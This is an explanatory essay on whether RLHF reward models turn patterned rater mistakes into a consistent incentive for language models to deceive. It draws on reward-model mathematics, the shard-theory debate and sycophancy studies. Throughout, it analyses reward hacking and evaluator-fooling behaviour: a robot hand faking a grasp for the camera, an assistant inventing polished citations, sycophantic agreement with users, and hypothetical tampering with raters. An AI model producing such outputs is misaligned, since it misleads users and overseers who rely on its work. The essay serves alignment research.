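# Whether a reward model turns occasional rater mistakes into a consistent incentive to deceive

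## How a rater's mistake reaches the model being trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot write a formula for it. In language models, it comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which a network learns to predict text, and it helps turn that network into an assistant. People compare samples of the model's output, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce output that the reward model scores highly.

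Raters sometimes mistakenly favour an output that misled them. Writers on AI safety disagree about how such mistakes affect the model being trained. Proponents of shard theory, an account of how past reinforcement builds up a model's dispositions, argue that deception that only occasionally gets past raters is reinforced too little to become a settled disposition. Their critics answer that a reward model gives the same exploitable output the same high score every time, and that such consistent reward could build a general ability to fool evaluators. Whether the critics are right about a particular training run depends on what happens between the rater's choice and the change in the model's weights.

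### From a comparison to an update

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the policy. The policy is the model being trained, whose outputs the reward model scores.

First, a rater sees two outputs and marks the better one. The standard form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their raters were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, averaging three to five seconds per comparison. Raters of language models compare passages of text, which take longer to judge and contain more to check.

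Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply, so a reward model is trained on human judgments to supply the rest. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. A mistaken judgment is a small part of the data, but whatever the reward model learns from it can affect the score of every later output.

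In the second step developers fit the reward model to the comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of output A and r(B) for its score of output B. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a rater prefers A, and if the scores are equal, it gives 50 percent. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only the difference between the scores affects this probability, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of 1 and 0.

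Training infers the scores from the raters' choices by adjusting the reward model until its predicted probabilities match those choices as closely as possible. If raters pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about one point. The gap is the same whether all 73 choices were well informed or A misled the rater in a third of them, because the data don't record which choices a better-informed rater would change.

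Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, so the predicted preference for A can never rise above 95 percent, however large the gap in scores. That is a reasonable model of scattered mistakes, which no visible feature of the prompt or output predicts. But patterned mistakes cluster where some recognisable feature is present, so a network that is good at predicting choices can learn to predict them too.

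In the third step, the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before this stage. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, so an exploit that requires very unusual outputs needs a high reward to outweigh the penalty. An exploit that looks like ordinary text incurs a much smaller penalty.

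Developers also differ in how often they ask raters for new judgements. In the 2017 experiments, all three processes ran at once, and people kept judging the policy's newest behaviour. This gives raters a chance to mark down a trick if they can detect it. They don't have that chance when the reward model stays fixed throughout a training run.

### Evaluators in 2026

A network trained on human comparisons is now one of several kinds of evaluator. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used all the main kinds. Rule-based checkers scored logic, code and instruction-following. For open-ended tasks, the developers used a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in text before estimating how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference answer. They trained it on preference pairs and converted its estimates into Bradley–Terry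 win rates. Another language model judged research reports against a rubric.

A rubric is a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the reward as a weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion, with weights chosen by the developers. Rubrics extend automated scoring to tasks with no single right answer. But according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this scoring depends strongly on the quality of whatever applies the rubric.

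Some developers have stopped using the older kind of reward model. For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers used rules and test cases for tasks with easily verified answers, and rubric-guided data with a generative reward model for other tasks. The policy network itself served as that reward model. They trained its judging and answering together, with only a small set of human annotations, and they describe the scoring as highly robust. This approach uses fewer human judgments, but it also means the evaluator and the policy can miss the same errors.

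Human mistakes affect these evaluators to different degrees. They most directly affect a reward model trained on human comparisons, because those comparisons are its only standard. The same is true of a generative reward model if people chose the preference pairs. Human mistakes reach a language-model judge with a rubric less directly, through the text it learned from, any preference training it has had, and the wording of the rubric. Wang and colleagues add that a reward from an AI judge also carries over that judge's own blind spots and biases. An automatic check has no rater's mistakes to copy, but a unit test can still be incomplete, and a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess with made-up reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

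Replacing people with a language-model judge can replace one set of patterned mistakes with another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared human choices with those of four such judges on 12,249 pairs of scientific answers. Only the people could consult the cited sources, yet the judges gave more weight to how varied those sources were. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points among people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points among the judges. The judges differed from one another on other features, so anyone assessing a training setup would have to test the particular judge it uses. For example, a higher number of citations lowered an answer's chances by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 points with Skywork, the only judge its developers had trained as a reward model, but had no significant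 effect with two of the others.

### The robot hand

The best-known case of a rater's mistake passing through a learned reward comes from OpenAI's 2017 work, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object (often described as a ball in later retellings). Raters judged the robot from video, and the policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

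Casper and colleagues classify the case as one of partial observability, because the raters saw a flat image of a three-dimensional scene and could not tell whether the hand was in front of the object or around it. Any rater with that camera angle would tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so the mistakes were systematic and more careful raters would not have helped much. Consistent with this explanation, OpenAI reports that it dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

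The case shows that a rater's mistake can reach the policy. It doesn't show how often this happens, since OpenAI published it as an animation with a short explanation. The policy also started from random movements, whereas a language model has already learned from pretraining a lot of ordinary good behaviour and a lot about how people fool one another. The case could therefore overstate or understate the risk of deception in language models.

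### An assistant that invents citations

A more typical case for language models is an assistant that writes short summaries of research literature. Most of its citations are genuine, but it occasionally invents a paper, with plausible authors and a real journal. Raters compare pairs of summaries and only sometimes check the citations. A summary that cites an invented paper loses if the rater looks the paper up, but may win otherwise. Such a win is a rater lapse, meaning that the rater has approved a misleading output that a well-informed rater would have rejected.

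If raters skip checking a citation whenever they are tired, and nothing on the page predicts it, their lapses are scattered. But if they skip the check when the citation looks polished, with a full list of authors and page numbers, the lapses are patterned, and the polished false citation may become an exploitable pattern, meaning a feature that the reward model scores above its real worth.

There is some evidence that raters behave like this. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared answers from language models that could search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their Bradley–Terry analysis, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273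 for irrelevant ones, so both were associated with winning to almost the same degree. The researchers stress that these are correlations. The irrelevant citations also pointed to real pages, whereas an invented paper is easier to expose if a rater checks.

Other raters do check citations. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to scientific questions and clearly preferred those with relevant citations that supported the claims. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. How often raters make mistakes therefore depends heavily on who they are and what they can consult.

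Expertise and time don't eliminate rater mistakes, though. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They also note that developers often pay by the example, which gives raters a reason to hurry, and that different raters' mistakes can be correlated. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash addressed fabrication more directly by giving zero reward to any response with a fabricated citation, but this rule only affects fabrications that the system detects.

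### What "deception" can mean

"Deceive" can mean at least three things, and people often shift between them when arguing about reward models. One is producing a misleading output, such as a summary with an invented citation. Such an output may be a one-off, and by itself it isn't evidence of how the model produced it.

If training makes misleading summaries more frequent, the policy has a habit of producing misleading outputs, and that habit can be quite simple. For example, a policy might have learned to end sentences in literature summaries with polished citations, whether or not the papers exist. It could do this without representing the evaluator at all. Similarly, a habit of moving the hand to a certain place would explain everything in OpenAI's video of robot policies that it said "trick the evaluators".

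The claim that a model has learned an evaluator-fooling computation is much stronger. Such a computation is a single internal process, used across many tasks, that works out what the evaluator will wrongly approve and then produces it. The same process would write the false citation in a literature summary and, in a programming task, code that passes the visible tests but fails elsewhere. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish policies that amplify surface features from policies that treat the evaluator as an object to manipulate. They expect stronger optimisation to push models from the first kind to the second, but this hypothesis is the point in dispute. The distinction matters in practice because a citation checker could end a citation habit, whereas a policy with an evaluator-fooling computation could look for something else the checker misses.

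For any given training setup, then, there are four questions to judge:

1. Are the lapses patterned? In the example, do raters miss invented citations more often when some visible feature is present?
2. Does the reward model reward the pattern, or does the fitting process average the mistakes away?
3. Does training then produce misleading outputs? The policy has to come across the pattern, and the gain in reward has to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model.
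4. Does one general computation lie behind those outputs, or has the policy picked up many separate habits that happen to score well?

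## What each side claims about deception that is rewarded only sometimes

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argues that a reward changes a network only by strengthening the computations that led to that reward. His critics mostly accept this mechanism but disagree with him about what the network learns when raters keep making the same kind of mistake.

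### Reward as a chisel

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares a loss function, the quantity that training lowers, to a chisel. It cuts circuits into the network and, like a sculptor's chisel, doesn't have to resemble what it shapes. If an agent puts away some trash and gets a reward, the update strengthens the computations that produced that action, which researchers call credit assignment. When similar computations keep leading to reward, they grow into a shard, a piece of decision-making that is active only in some contexts. Turner thinks human values work this way too. For example, someone who values doing well at school has an influence that favours studying in a range of situations, alongside many other influences.

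On this account, a reward function can contain errors and still work. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. Turner argues against the common AI safety plan of writing a reward function accurate enough that a very capable system could maximise it without doing harm, then making the system care about nothing else. He thinks writing such a function is probably harder than the whole problem of getting an AI to behave well.

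Turner's main evidence is that people don't usually live to maximise their own brain's reward signal, even though that signal is easy to game. He cites a medical case from the 1980s in which a woman with chronic pain could stimulate her own brain through an electrode. She pressed the button for whole days and neglected her family and her health. Turner takes the case to show that good human values can't come from maximising the signal. But the button worked every time, so the case also shows what a perfectly reliable reward can do. One patient proves little about language models, and Turner gives the human comparison only modest weight, roughly a factor of two in the odds.

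In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he imagines training an AI to care about diamonds. The AI starts as a pretrained network, learns to move a robot by imitating people, and then gets a reward whenever it approaches a diamond. The tasks grow harder, from walking across a room to solving mazes and winning at chess, and each ends with a diamond. The trainers sometimes swap in other objects and penalise the AI for approaching them.

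Suppose a trainer mistakenly rewards the AI when it wasn't approaching a diamond. Turner expects the mistake to weakly strengthen some stray rule, such as turning around near a wall, and he thinks this is fine as long as it doesn't happen too often. The next mistake will probably strengthen a different rule. But the diamond shard plays a part in nearly every reward, so it grows much faster than any of these stray rules.

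The same reasoning applies to the assistant that sometimes invents a citation. If a tired rater misses it, the reward strengthens whatever produced that summary. Most of what it strengthens is ordinary skill that honest summaries also use, such as reading the prompt and putting findings in order. Whenever another rater catches an invented paper, training discourages the habit of inventing them. Training therefore reinforces the habit only slightly and inconsistently, and shard theory predicts a weak disposition at most.

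Two features of the diamond story don't carry over to RLHF, though. Turner's example is a scattered lapse, so we can't infer from it what patterned lapses would do. He also expects his AI to develop only a weak shard for human approval, because approval caused few of its rewards. In RLHF every reward depends on an evaluator's approval, so that reason for optimism doesn't apply.

### Wentworth's convincing fakes

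Commenting on the diamond post, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised the problem of patterned mistakes. An early version of the post claimed that the presence of a diamond would "perfectly" separate rewarded approaches from penalised ones, which Wentworth called a fatal flaw. He argued that because human labels contain mistakes, an AI that represented the labelling process would match the labels more often than one that represented diamonds, so training would favour it.

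Pope replied that it is very hard for neural networks to infer a distant process from its effects, and that people learn about their own reward circuitry from neuroscience, not by noticing what feels good. He added that networks trained with standard methods will readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of learning a more complex rule that explains them.

Wentworth partly accepted this and weakened his claim. He said the AI wouldn't need to model the whole labelling process, because human errors usually contain simple patterns that it could learn separately. He gave the robot hand as an example. This version is harder to answer, and Pope agreed that something like it happens. But he expected the AI to end up with many shards, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond. If its trainers thought of diamonds as jewellery, for instance, it might prefer polished stones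 to rough ones.

Turner then asked what would go wrong if he rewarded the AI 99 percent of the time for cut gems and 90 percent of the time for uncut ones. He suggested that it would just lean a little towards cut gems. Wentworth answered that these errors were harmless because the trainer was only failing to reward something good. The dangerous error, he said, is to reward something bad, such as a convincing fake. That reward strengthens a shard for things that look like diamonds, which may override the diamond shard when the two later conflict.

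He also thought the AI would probably already have a concept that covers both real diamonds and good fakes, since they turn up in similar jewellery and are natural to group together. Trainers could penalise the fakes they recognised, but this wouldn't help with the ones that fooled them.

Turner still didn't think this was dangerous, because many of the AI's rewards would come from settings where a shard for visual deception would be irrelevant, such as a text game about collecting diamonds. He expected a shard for "what naive people would see as a diamond" to be relatively complex and "gradient starved", so a few rewards would not change it much.

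Gradient starvation happens when one part of a network already produces the rewarded behaviour, so training adds little to the other parts. For example, a simple policy might add up its shards' influences into a number z and approach an object with probability σ(z), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. After a rewarded approach, the update to z is proportional to 1 − σ(z). This factor is 0.5 when the chance of approaching is 50 percent, but 0.02 once the diamond shard has raised that chance to 98 percent. Any other shard that favours the same action then gets an update only one twenty-fifth as large.

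This works against a rival shard as long as both shards favor the same action, but it gives much less protection in Wentworth's case. If the AI can tell that the object is a fake, the diamond shard won't make it approach, so an approach may be unlikely, and rewarding an unlikely approach produces a large update. The rarity of such rewards protects the AI. If the AI can't tell, it has made an honest mistake, and the reward strengthens the diamond shard. Similarly, training can teach a language model to pass off a nonexistent paper as real only if the model has some internal sign that the paper doesn't exist.

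### Does the harm grow in proportion to the errors?

Wentworth had another reason to think a few errors could matter a lot. He expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with how often it matched the reward signal better than its rivals. Suppose a diamond shard and a shard that accepts fakes agree on 990 of 1,000 rewarded cases, and only the shard that accepts fakes matches the reward in the other ten. If each of those ten cases doubles that shard's weight relative to the diamond shard, its relative weight grows 1,024-fold. If influence grows only in proportion to the number of rewards, the same ten cases give it an advantage of about one percent.

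Turner objected that this treats reinforcement learning as a contest between predictors, whereas a policy's update depends on the actions it took and the rewards that followed. He guessed that harm grows roughly linearly with the share of errors in a given kind of situation. He expected a new shard's chance of forming to fall exponentially with its distance from the concepts the network already has, so a shard that needs several new concepts would be much less likely to form than one that uses a single existing concept.

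He also admitted that his account would probably fail under exponential growth, even with perfect labels, because a few shards would come to control most decisions. This mattered because he was relying on variety. He compared an AI with many shards to a bargaining table, where more interests mean a better chance that some of them are good. Wentworth had already argued, in answer to Pope's picture of a large collection of shards, that shards can fail together, since the conditions that mislead one will often mislead others.

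Neither Wentworth nor Turner had any measurements. Wentworth later said that the exponential form was not obvious and that his argument didn't depend on it. He thought long training on varied data might be enough to favour a shard that fitted the errors, or that competition might be enough if the strongest shard alone made the decision. Turner became slightly more worried about errors.

Turner also conceded, more importantly for RLHF, that trainers may need to reward the AI carefully in the situations it meets during training. But he claimed that they don't need a reward function that would stay accurate for every plan a very capable AI could imagine. He also pointed out that a policy learns only from what it tries, so an error it never encounters can't train it. This defence works well against exotic failures but less well against polished false citations, which a language model is likely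 to produce from the start.

### The case that errors are regular

The best-known statement of the opposing view is item 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings must therefore include these errors, so a system that learns faithfully from human feedback will learn to expect higher scores in exactly the cases where people get things wrong. He adds that perfectly maximising such ratings would be fatal.

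In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Wentworth discusses the item with Eli Tyre and points out that its last step is conditional. That step describes what would happen if an AI maximised human ratings, but doesn't establish whether training would produce an AI that tried to. So someone could accept all of Yudkowsky's claims about raters and still agree with Turner about the policy.

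Tyre describes a more gradual process, in which people rating a system's outputs punish the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss. He suggests that over time this could turn accidental misrepresentation into increasingly sophisticated deception. As an alternative, he considers training a reward model on people's ratings of a fixed set of descriptions, which can't adapt to the raters. But he says this only "pushes the problem back one step", because the system trained against the reward model can learn to game it just as it would have gamed a person.

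This is close to the consistency reply, but Tyre doesn't say that a reward model makes matters worse. His account gives a reason to think it might make deception less sophisticated. He says deception becomes subtler because raters catch the crude attempts. If a fixed reward model gives a crude trick a high score every time, training puts little pressure on the policy to learn a subtler one.

Tyre and Wentworth also disagree about what the AI would learn to pursue. Wentworth thinks a capable AI would probably have concepts of both human happiness and the rating process. Whenever the two conflict in training, following the ratings earns more reward, so he expects the ratings to become its goal. Tyre replies that an AI won't have a detailed model of the rating process early on. By the time it does, it may already have simpler motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, and may act to protect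 them.

Wentworth argues that training could penalise an AI for tampering with its raters and still teach it the wrong lesson. He imagines a simulated test in which the AI could force its raters to approve of everything. It declines because it works out that the real people watching the test would mark it down. Training then strengthens that reasoning, which would lead the AI to tamper once it could reach the real raters. A good test result is therefore compatible with either side's view of what the AI has learned.

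Wentworth's argument depends on the AI planning with an explicit model of the world. He thinks any truly general intelligence would mostly work like that. Tyre wasn't convinced, and guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. A commenter on the dialogue thought Turner's arguments made sense for ChatGPT-style training, which combines imitation with feedback on individual actions, but not for an AI that could find large amounts of new information and build on it.

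### Predicting the rater or reasoning like one

Zack Davis presents the same disagreement as a play in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). Doomimir, the pessimist, says that because raters make mistakes, training pushes a model towards "playing the training game", which means modelling the process that assigns rewards. Simplicia, the optimist, finds this philosophically plausible. But she can't reconcile it with experiments in which networks learned to classify images well even though most of their labels were wrong, and the play ends before Doomimir replies.

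Wentworth and Davis continued the argument in the comments, where Wentworth wrote as Doomimir but noted that he didn't necessarily share all of the character's opinions. Davis cited a distinction from Paul Christiano's essay *Two Kinds of Generalization* (2015). A system that labels videos might predict what label a person would give, or it might connect videos with descriptions roughly as a human brain does. The two systems would agree on ordinary videos. But if a video showed only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labelled it an apple, the system that predicts people might label it an apple, because a person might take the money.

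Christiano's distinction is between a policy that reasons about the rater, as one with an evaluator-fooling computation does, and a policy that reasons as a good rater would, having learned good work from examples. In Davis's summary, Christiano expected a search for the shortest program to favour predicting the person, and a search for small circuits to favour reasoning like a person. Davis thought that current language models looked more like the second. He regarded whether this would continue as an empirical question about how networks generalise and how developers had trained a particular one.

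As Doomimir, Wentworth answered that bribing a rater isn't a complicated idea, and that pretraining on the internet makes it easier for a model to learn how to exploit people. Davis replied that the robot hand was a less worrying precedent for language models, because they get most of their abilities from pretraining and change relatively little afterwards. He asked why language models, if they know how to bribe and threaten people, don't try it on their raters.

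Wentworth answered that bribes and threats don't work very well on raters. He expected models to learn less obvious tricks, and gave citations as an example. Raters and developers don't have time to check them thoroughly, but detailed citations sound good, so training rewards them and the model learns to make things up. This plausibly explains how the habit could start, but the result could be a separate habit. The example therefore supports Wentworth's claim about patterned errors much better than Doomimir's claim about the training game.

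In answer to item 20, Turner cited experiments in which networks generalised well even when the wrong labels favoured classes that were easy to confuse, and concluded that rater error was not an obvious lethality. Wentworth objected that the correct label in those experiments had remained at least as common as any wrong one, whereas raters may choose the wrong answer most of the time in some kinds of cases. Turner clarified that he still expected labelling mistakes to make some things go "meaningfully wrong". He and Wentworth therefore agreed that patterned errors do damage, but still disputed how much.

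### The consistency reply as a chain of premises

Nobody in these exchanges makes the whole argument that a reward model turns occasional lapses into a consistent incentive to deceive. It needs five premises, some of which have published authors:

1. **Rater lapses are patterned.** Yudkowsky claims this in item 20, and Wentworth repeats it in his exchanges with Turner and Davis.
2. **A reward model trained on the raters' choices scores the pattern above its real worth.** This also follows from item 20, if the reward model copies human feedback faithfully.
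3. **The reward model gives the pattern a high score every time and in many contexts, where raters would have approved it only sometimes.** This premise is a reconstruction. Tyre says that a policy can game a reward model, but not that the reward becomes more regular.
4. **The policy comes across the pattern, and training strengthens it because it earns more than honest work.** Tyre and Wentworth both make general versions of this claim.
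5. **Because these rewards come from many contexts, training builds a single process that works out what the evaluator will wrongly approve.** This is also a reconstruction. Wentworth and Doomimir expect a similar result, but they don't derive it from the consistency of a reward model.

Shard theory gives some support to the claim that training would build a single process. Turner expects the diamond shard to become active in most situations because training strengthens it in a wide range of them. If a shard for fooling evaluators earned reward in literature summaries, programming and medical advice, it should also become active in most situations.

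But Turner's diamond shard spreads because a diamond is present every time. A polished false citation has little in common with code that passes only the visible tests, except that an evaluator wrongly approves both. Training could strengthen the policy's use of that shared feature only if the policy already represented and used it. If a separate habit already earns the reward in each context, gradient starvation could keep a general process based on the shared feature weak. A perfectly consistent reward model could therefore still produce only a collection of separate habits.

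### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect a model to learn some bad habits when raters' mistakes follow a pattern. Pope expected the diamond-seeking AI to prefer polished stones, and so would not be surprised if a model learned to write polished false citations.

The two sides differ over what happens when raters improve. If raters approved half as many invented citations, Turner's linear guess implies that the disposition to invent them would be about half as strong. The consistency reply implies that it might hardly change, as long as the reward model still scored invented citations above honest ones.

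The two sides also disagree about what happens when developers fix a particular weakness. If developers retrain the reward model to penalise invented citations and then continue training the policy, a policy that has only learned a habit of inventing citations should gradually lose it and behave much the same on other tasks. A policy that has learned a computation for fooling evaluators should switch to another exploit, perhaps citing a genuine paper that doesn't support the claim. It should also find that exploit sooner than a policy that had never learned to exploit an evaluator.

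## Checking whether the reward model averages the mistakes out or rewards them everywhere

A fixed reward model gives an output the same score every time, but that score can be low or high. Consistent scoring therefore creates a consistent incentive to deceive only if the misleading output scores above the honest alternative, and does so in unrelated subjects. We can't tell whether either condition holds from how often raters make mistakes, because the same error rate can produce a reward model that always penalises a deception or one that reliably rewards part of it.

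### One lapse rate, two reward models

Suppose raters repeatedly compare an honest literature summary with one that contains an invented citation, and prefer the invention in 20 percent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that percentage into a score gap equal to the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses:

ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39

If nothing visible predicts which comparisons will go wrong, the reward model can't do better than learn this single gap, which puts the invented citation 1.39 points below the honest summary every time. Inventing a paper would win a policy one comparison in five if it learned directly from the raters, but none if it learned from this reward model, so consistency works against deception here. This result is better than the weak bad habit Turner was prepared to accept.

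Scattered lapses still weaken the penalty. If more careful raters had preferred the invention only 5 percent of the time, the gap would have been −2.94, so the lapses removed more than half of it.

Now suppose the same 20 percent has a structure. In a quarter of the comparisons the invented citation is polished, and it fools raters 65 percent of the time. In the other three quarters it looks plain and fools them 5 percent of the time. The overall rate hasn't changed, since 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20. A reward model that can't detect polish still fits −1.39 to everything, but one that can detect it fits two different gaps:

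- polished: ln(0.65 / 0.35) = +0.62
- plain: ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94

The polished invention now outscores the honest summary every time, although raters would have rejected it in 35 percent of cases. The reward model also penalizes plain inventions more heavily than before, and its average gap across all comparisons is −2.05, compared with −1.39 when the lapses were scattered. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that patterned lapses had made the reward model safer.

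Patterned mistakes reverse the sign of the reward gap only if the feature picks out cases in which the misleading output wins more than half the time. If polished inventions had fooled raters in 40 percent of comparisons, the gap would have been −0.41 and the reward model would still have penalised them. This condition is hard to meet when the honest summary is just as good in other respects. It is easier to meet when no relevant study was found, because raters may then prefer an invention that seems more helpful than an honest admission.

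### When honest answers are polished too

The calculation so far included only plain honest summaries. In practice, many honest summaries also have polished citations, and the two fitted gaps don't determine how the reward model will score them. We set the score of a plain, honest summary at zero. At least two accounts of the raters fit the same data.

On the first account, raters like polish in any summary but still notice most invented citations. Polish then adds 3.56 points, the difference between +0.62 and −2.94. On the second account, polish stops raters from checking, so they miss the invented citation. A polished summary then gains 0.62 points whether its citation is real or invented.

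| Summary | Score if polish is a bonus | Score if polish is a cover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, honest | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, invented | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Polished, honest | +3.56 | +0.62 |
| Polished, invented | +0.62 | +0.62 |

The reward model doesn't reward deception itself in either column. If polish is a bonus, the policy does best by citing real papers in a polished way, and inventing one lowers its reward by 2.94 points. It gains from inventing only when it has no real paper to cite, because a polished invention still scores higher than a plain, honest summary. If polish is a cover, inventing a paper earns as much reward as citing a suitable real one, so the policy can choose whichever is easier.

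The distinction matters for the consistency reply because a policy could earn all of the extra reward in either column through a habit of polishing its citations, which is separate from a habit of deceiving. To tell the two accounts apart, we need to compare polished, invented summaries with polished, honest ones, and ordinary preference data may contain such comparisons only by accident.

### What the image-classifier results cover

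Optimists about rater mistakes, such as Simplicia in Davis's play, often cite older experiments in which image classifiers learned well from badly mislabelled data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises that literature as showing that neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label corruption with only a moderate loss in performance. It adds that systematic errors push a network in a particular direction and that standard training doesn't remove them.

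A classifier can tolerate many random labeling errors because the correct label can still be the most common one. Suppose someone replaces 80 percent of the labels in a set of pictures of the ten digits with digits chosen at random. Pictures of a seven are then labeled "seven" 28 percent of the time, 20 percent because the label was left alone and 8 percent because the random digit happened to be a seven. Each of the other labels appears 8 percent of the time. Although 72 percent of the labels are wrong, a classifier that learns these frequencies and chooses the most common label can be very accurate.

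This protection depends on the errors being spread thinly over many wrong answers. A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so every error goes to it. Once errors pass 50 percent in some recognisable group, such as the polished citations in the example, the best guess for that group becomes wrong. A classifier also only has to rank the right answer first, whereas the size of a reward model's scores matters in training, and even scattered errors shrink the gap between scores. The image results support the claim that scattered errors average out but, as Wentworth objected, they give no reason to expect the same of patterned errors.

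Researchers who train language models with automatic checkers now make a similar distinction. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates randomly generated wrong answers from real-world errors, which it describes as often systematic and ambiguous.

But a policy can't always exploit a systematic error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty checkers, describes a case in which leaky tests for short programming problems inflated the reward during training. Accuracy on held-out problems didn't change, and the volume of false passes didn't grow over 800 training steps. The synthesis concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when the policy can't turn them into reward. Such errors can still reduce accuracy, however. When the reference answers were wrong in ways typical of the model's own mistakes, average accuracy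 on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

### How rater bias becomes reward bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a general version of the two-group calculation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. For each prompt containing such a belief, they sort the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it.

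A comparison between two agreeing responses can't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. The derivation therefore uses only mixed pairs, which contain one response of each type. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in a given mixed pair. The mixed-pair bias statistic for a prompt x is

B(x) = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs,

where the average gives more weight to responses that the starting model is more likely to produce. The logarithm is there because ln(P / (1 − P)) is exactly the score gap that a Bradley–Terry reward model needs in order to predict P. If the raters' choices fit that model, and the reward model is flexible enough and has unlimited data, then B(x) equals the average score of the agreeing responses minus the average score of the correcting ones. A positive value means that the reward model favours agreement on that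 prompt.

The same statistic applies to the citation example, with "invented" in place of "agreeing". It is −2.05 across all the invented citations but +0.62 across the polished ones alone, so the result depends on which citations an auditor averages over.

A high win rate doesn't guarantee a positive statistic either. If we reverse the proportions in the example, so that 80 percent of the inventions are polished and 20 percent are plain, inventions win 53 percent of all comparisons. But the average gap is −0.09, because log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided losses. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100 percent. Counting how often misleading answers win is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

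Real raters' choices won't fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the relevant probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average. The reward model is then certain to favour agreement only if B(x) exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10 and 90 percent and an average error of two percentage points, that threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55.5 percent. Below the threshold, the reward gap can have the wrong sign. The researchers construct a case with four responses in which B(x) is about +0.32 but the reward gap is about −0.07.

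Raters who favour agreement may favour it for users on both sides of a controversy, so collecting a balanced set of opinions wouldn't remove the bias. The reward model could then learn to reward agreement on any topic, as the consistency reply assumes. The researchers suggest that raters may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses.

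The researchers then measured the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting responses in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This proportion was similar across question sets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply. When the researchers used a reward model to choose the best of several responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

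In these measurements, the reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but scored false agreement higher on a large minority of prompts from several sources. They therefore neither averaged the bias out nor rewarded agreement everywhere. One possible explanation is that a reward model that has learned the relevant fact can score the correction higher despite a general preference for agreement, but the experiment didn't test this.

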